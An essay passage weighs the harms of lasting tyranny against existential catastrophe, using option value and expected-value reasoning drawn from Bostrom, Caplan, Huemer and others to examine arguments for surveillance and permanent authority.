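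The value of h depends greatly on how long a tyranny lasts. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of ending each year would have an 87 per cent chance of ending within a century. If better control cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime's chance of ending within a century would be under 10 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some inventions that help people gain power, including lie detection and surveillance, would also help them keep it, but adds that surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime trying to make itself permanent would face resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world, though a world government would face it only from its citizens.

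Tyranny can be harder to recover from than a catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and the survivors could rebuild within a few generations. A thousand-year tyranny might do more harm than that, in which case h would be greater than 1. Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction." Comparisons of the two dangers should therefore specify the catastrophe, because preventing extinction may justify much more power than preventing a terrible but survivable pandemic.

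### The value of keeping options open

When people expect to learn more, a choice they can reverse is worth more than an otherwise equal choice they cannot. Economists call the difference *option value*. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A permanent protector would halve any risk but bring an expected 4 points of abuse. Appointing one now would remove 5 points of risk on average, for a net gain of 1 point.

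Now suppose research will soon show whether the technology is dangerous. If people wait for the result and appoint the protector only if the technology is dangerous, they gain 6 points half the time, or 3 on average. That is 2 points more than they gain by appointing the protector now, so waiting is better if the delay adds less than 2 points of expected harm. A temporary pause on the technology could keep that harm low, if people can be sure the pause will end.

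Option value can also favour acting early, since some technologies are as hard to recall as a dictator is to remove. For this reason, Barnett wanted governments to track AI chips while they still can. But option value supports restraint that people could later undo much more than it supports a permanent authority, because an option's value depends on people still being free to use it.

Waiting for clearer evidence also assumes that people will act on it. Bostrom doubts this, because both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger and still managed only limited disarmament over several decades. His doubt is reasonable, but the example does not show that stronger governments would have done better, because the governments that failed to disarm were the strongest in the world.

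Caplan's case for keeping many countries also rests partly on option value. Separate governments can try different policies, and people can see which work and sometimes move. A single authority would lose that comparison, as Bostrom also warned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that racing to build far more capable AI is likely to go very wrong, yet it lists how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism as an open research question. It also asks what minimum intervention in other countries could keep the world stable.

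### When the stakes seem infinite

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer describes how an argument about extinction could lead to a very intrusive state. He supposes that humanity could survive for another million years with an average population of 8 billion. If each life lasted 80 years, that would be 100 trillion lives. A decision with a one in a million chance of causing extinction would therefore carry an expected loss of 100 million lives.

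Huemer expects technology to become more powerful and cheaper until one person can destroy everything. Like Bostrom, he doubts that lesser measures would be enough, so he sees monitoring everyone, government officials above all, as the only remaining option. He disliked this conclusion and asked his readers for a better one. When one reader objected that states themselves threaten human existence, he agreed but said the objection did not address the threat from a lone individual.

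Huemer rules out concentration camps and bans on criticism, but his formula could still favour them. Measured against 100 trillion lives, a tyranny that killed 100 million people and then ended would have an h of one in a million. Even if that tyranny were certain and unstoppable, the formula would favour it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. If the future had infinite value, any reduction in that chance would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

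The enormous number applies to both sides of the comparison. A surveillance state might also become permanent, or cause extinction through a war or a failed experiment, and either outcome could mean the loss of the same 100 trillion lives. If the chance of that were one in a million, it would cancel the benefit. The answer then depends on whether surveillance is more likely to prevent such a loss or to cause one. Both probabilities are tiny and nobody can measure either, so an official who wants more power can always claim that prevention is more likely.

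Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent this by requiring governments to justify limits on freedom with more than "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This rule seems right for permanent or sweeping powers, but it is too strict to apply to every precaution. In early 1939 a reasonable physicist could have doubted that a chain reaction was possible, but it was still sensible to ask scientists to delay a few papers. Cremer and Kemp ask people who analyse these risks to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and let the public judge them. People could then notice when somebody had treated the deaths of 100 million people as negligible, though openness would not make the estimates accurate.
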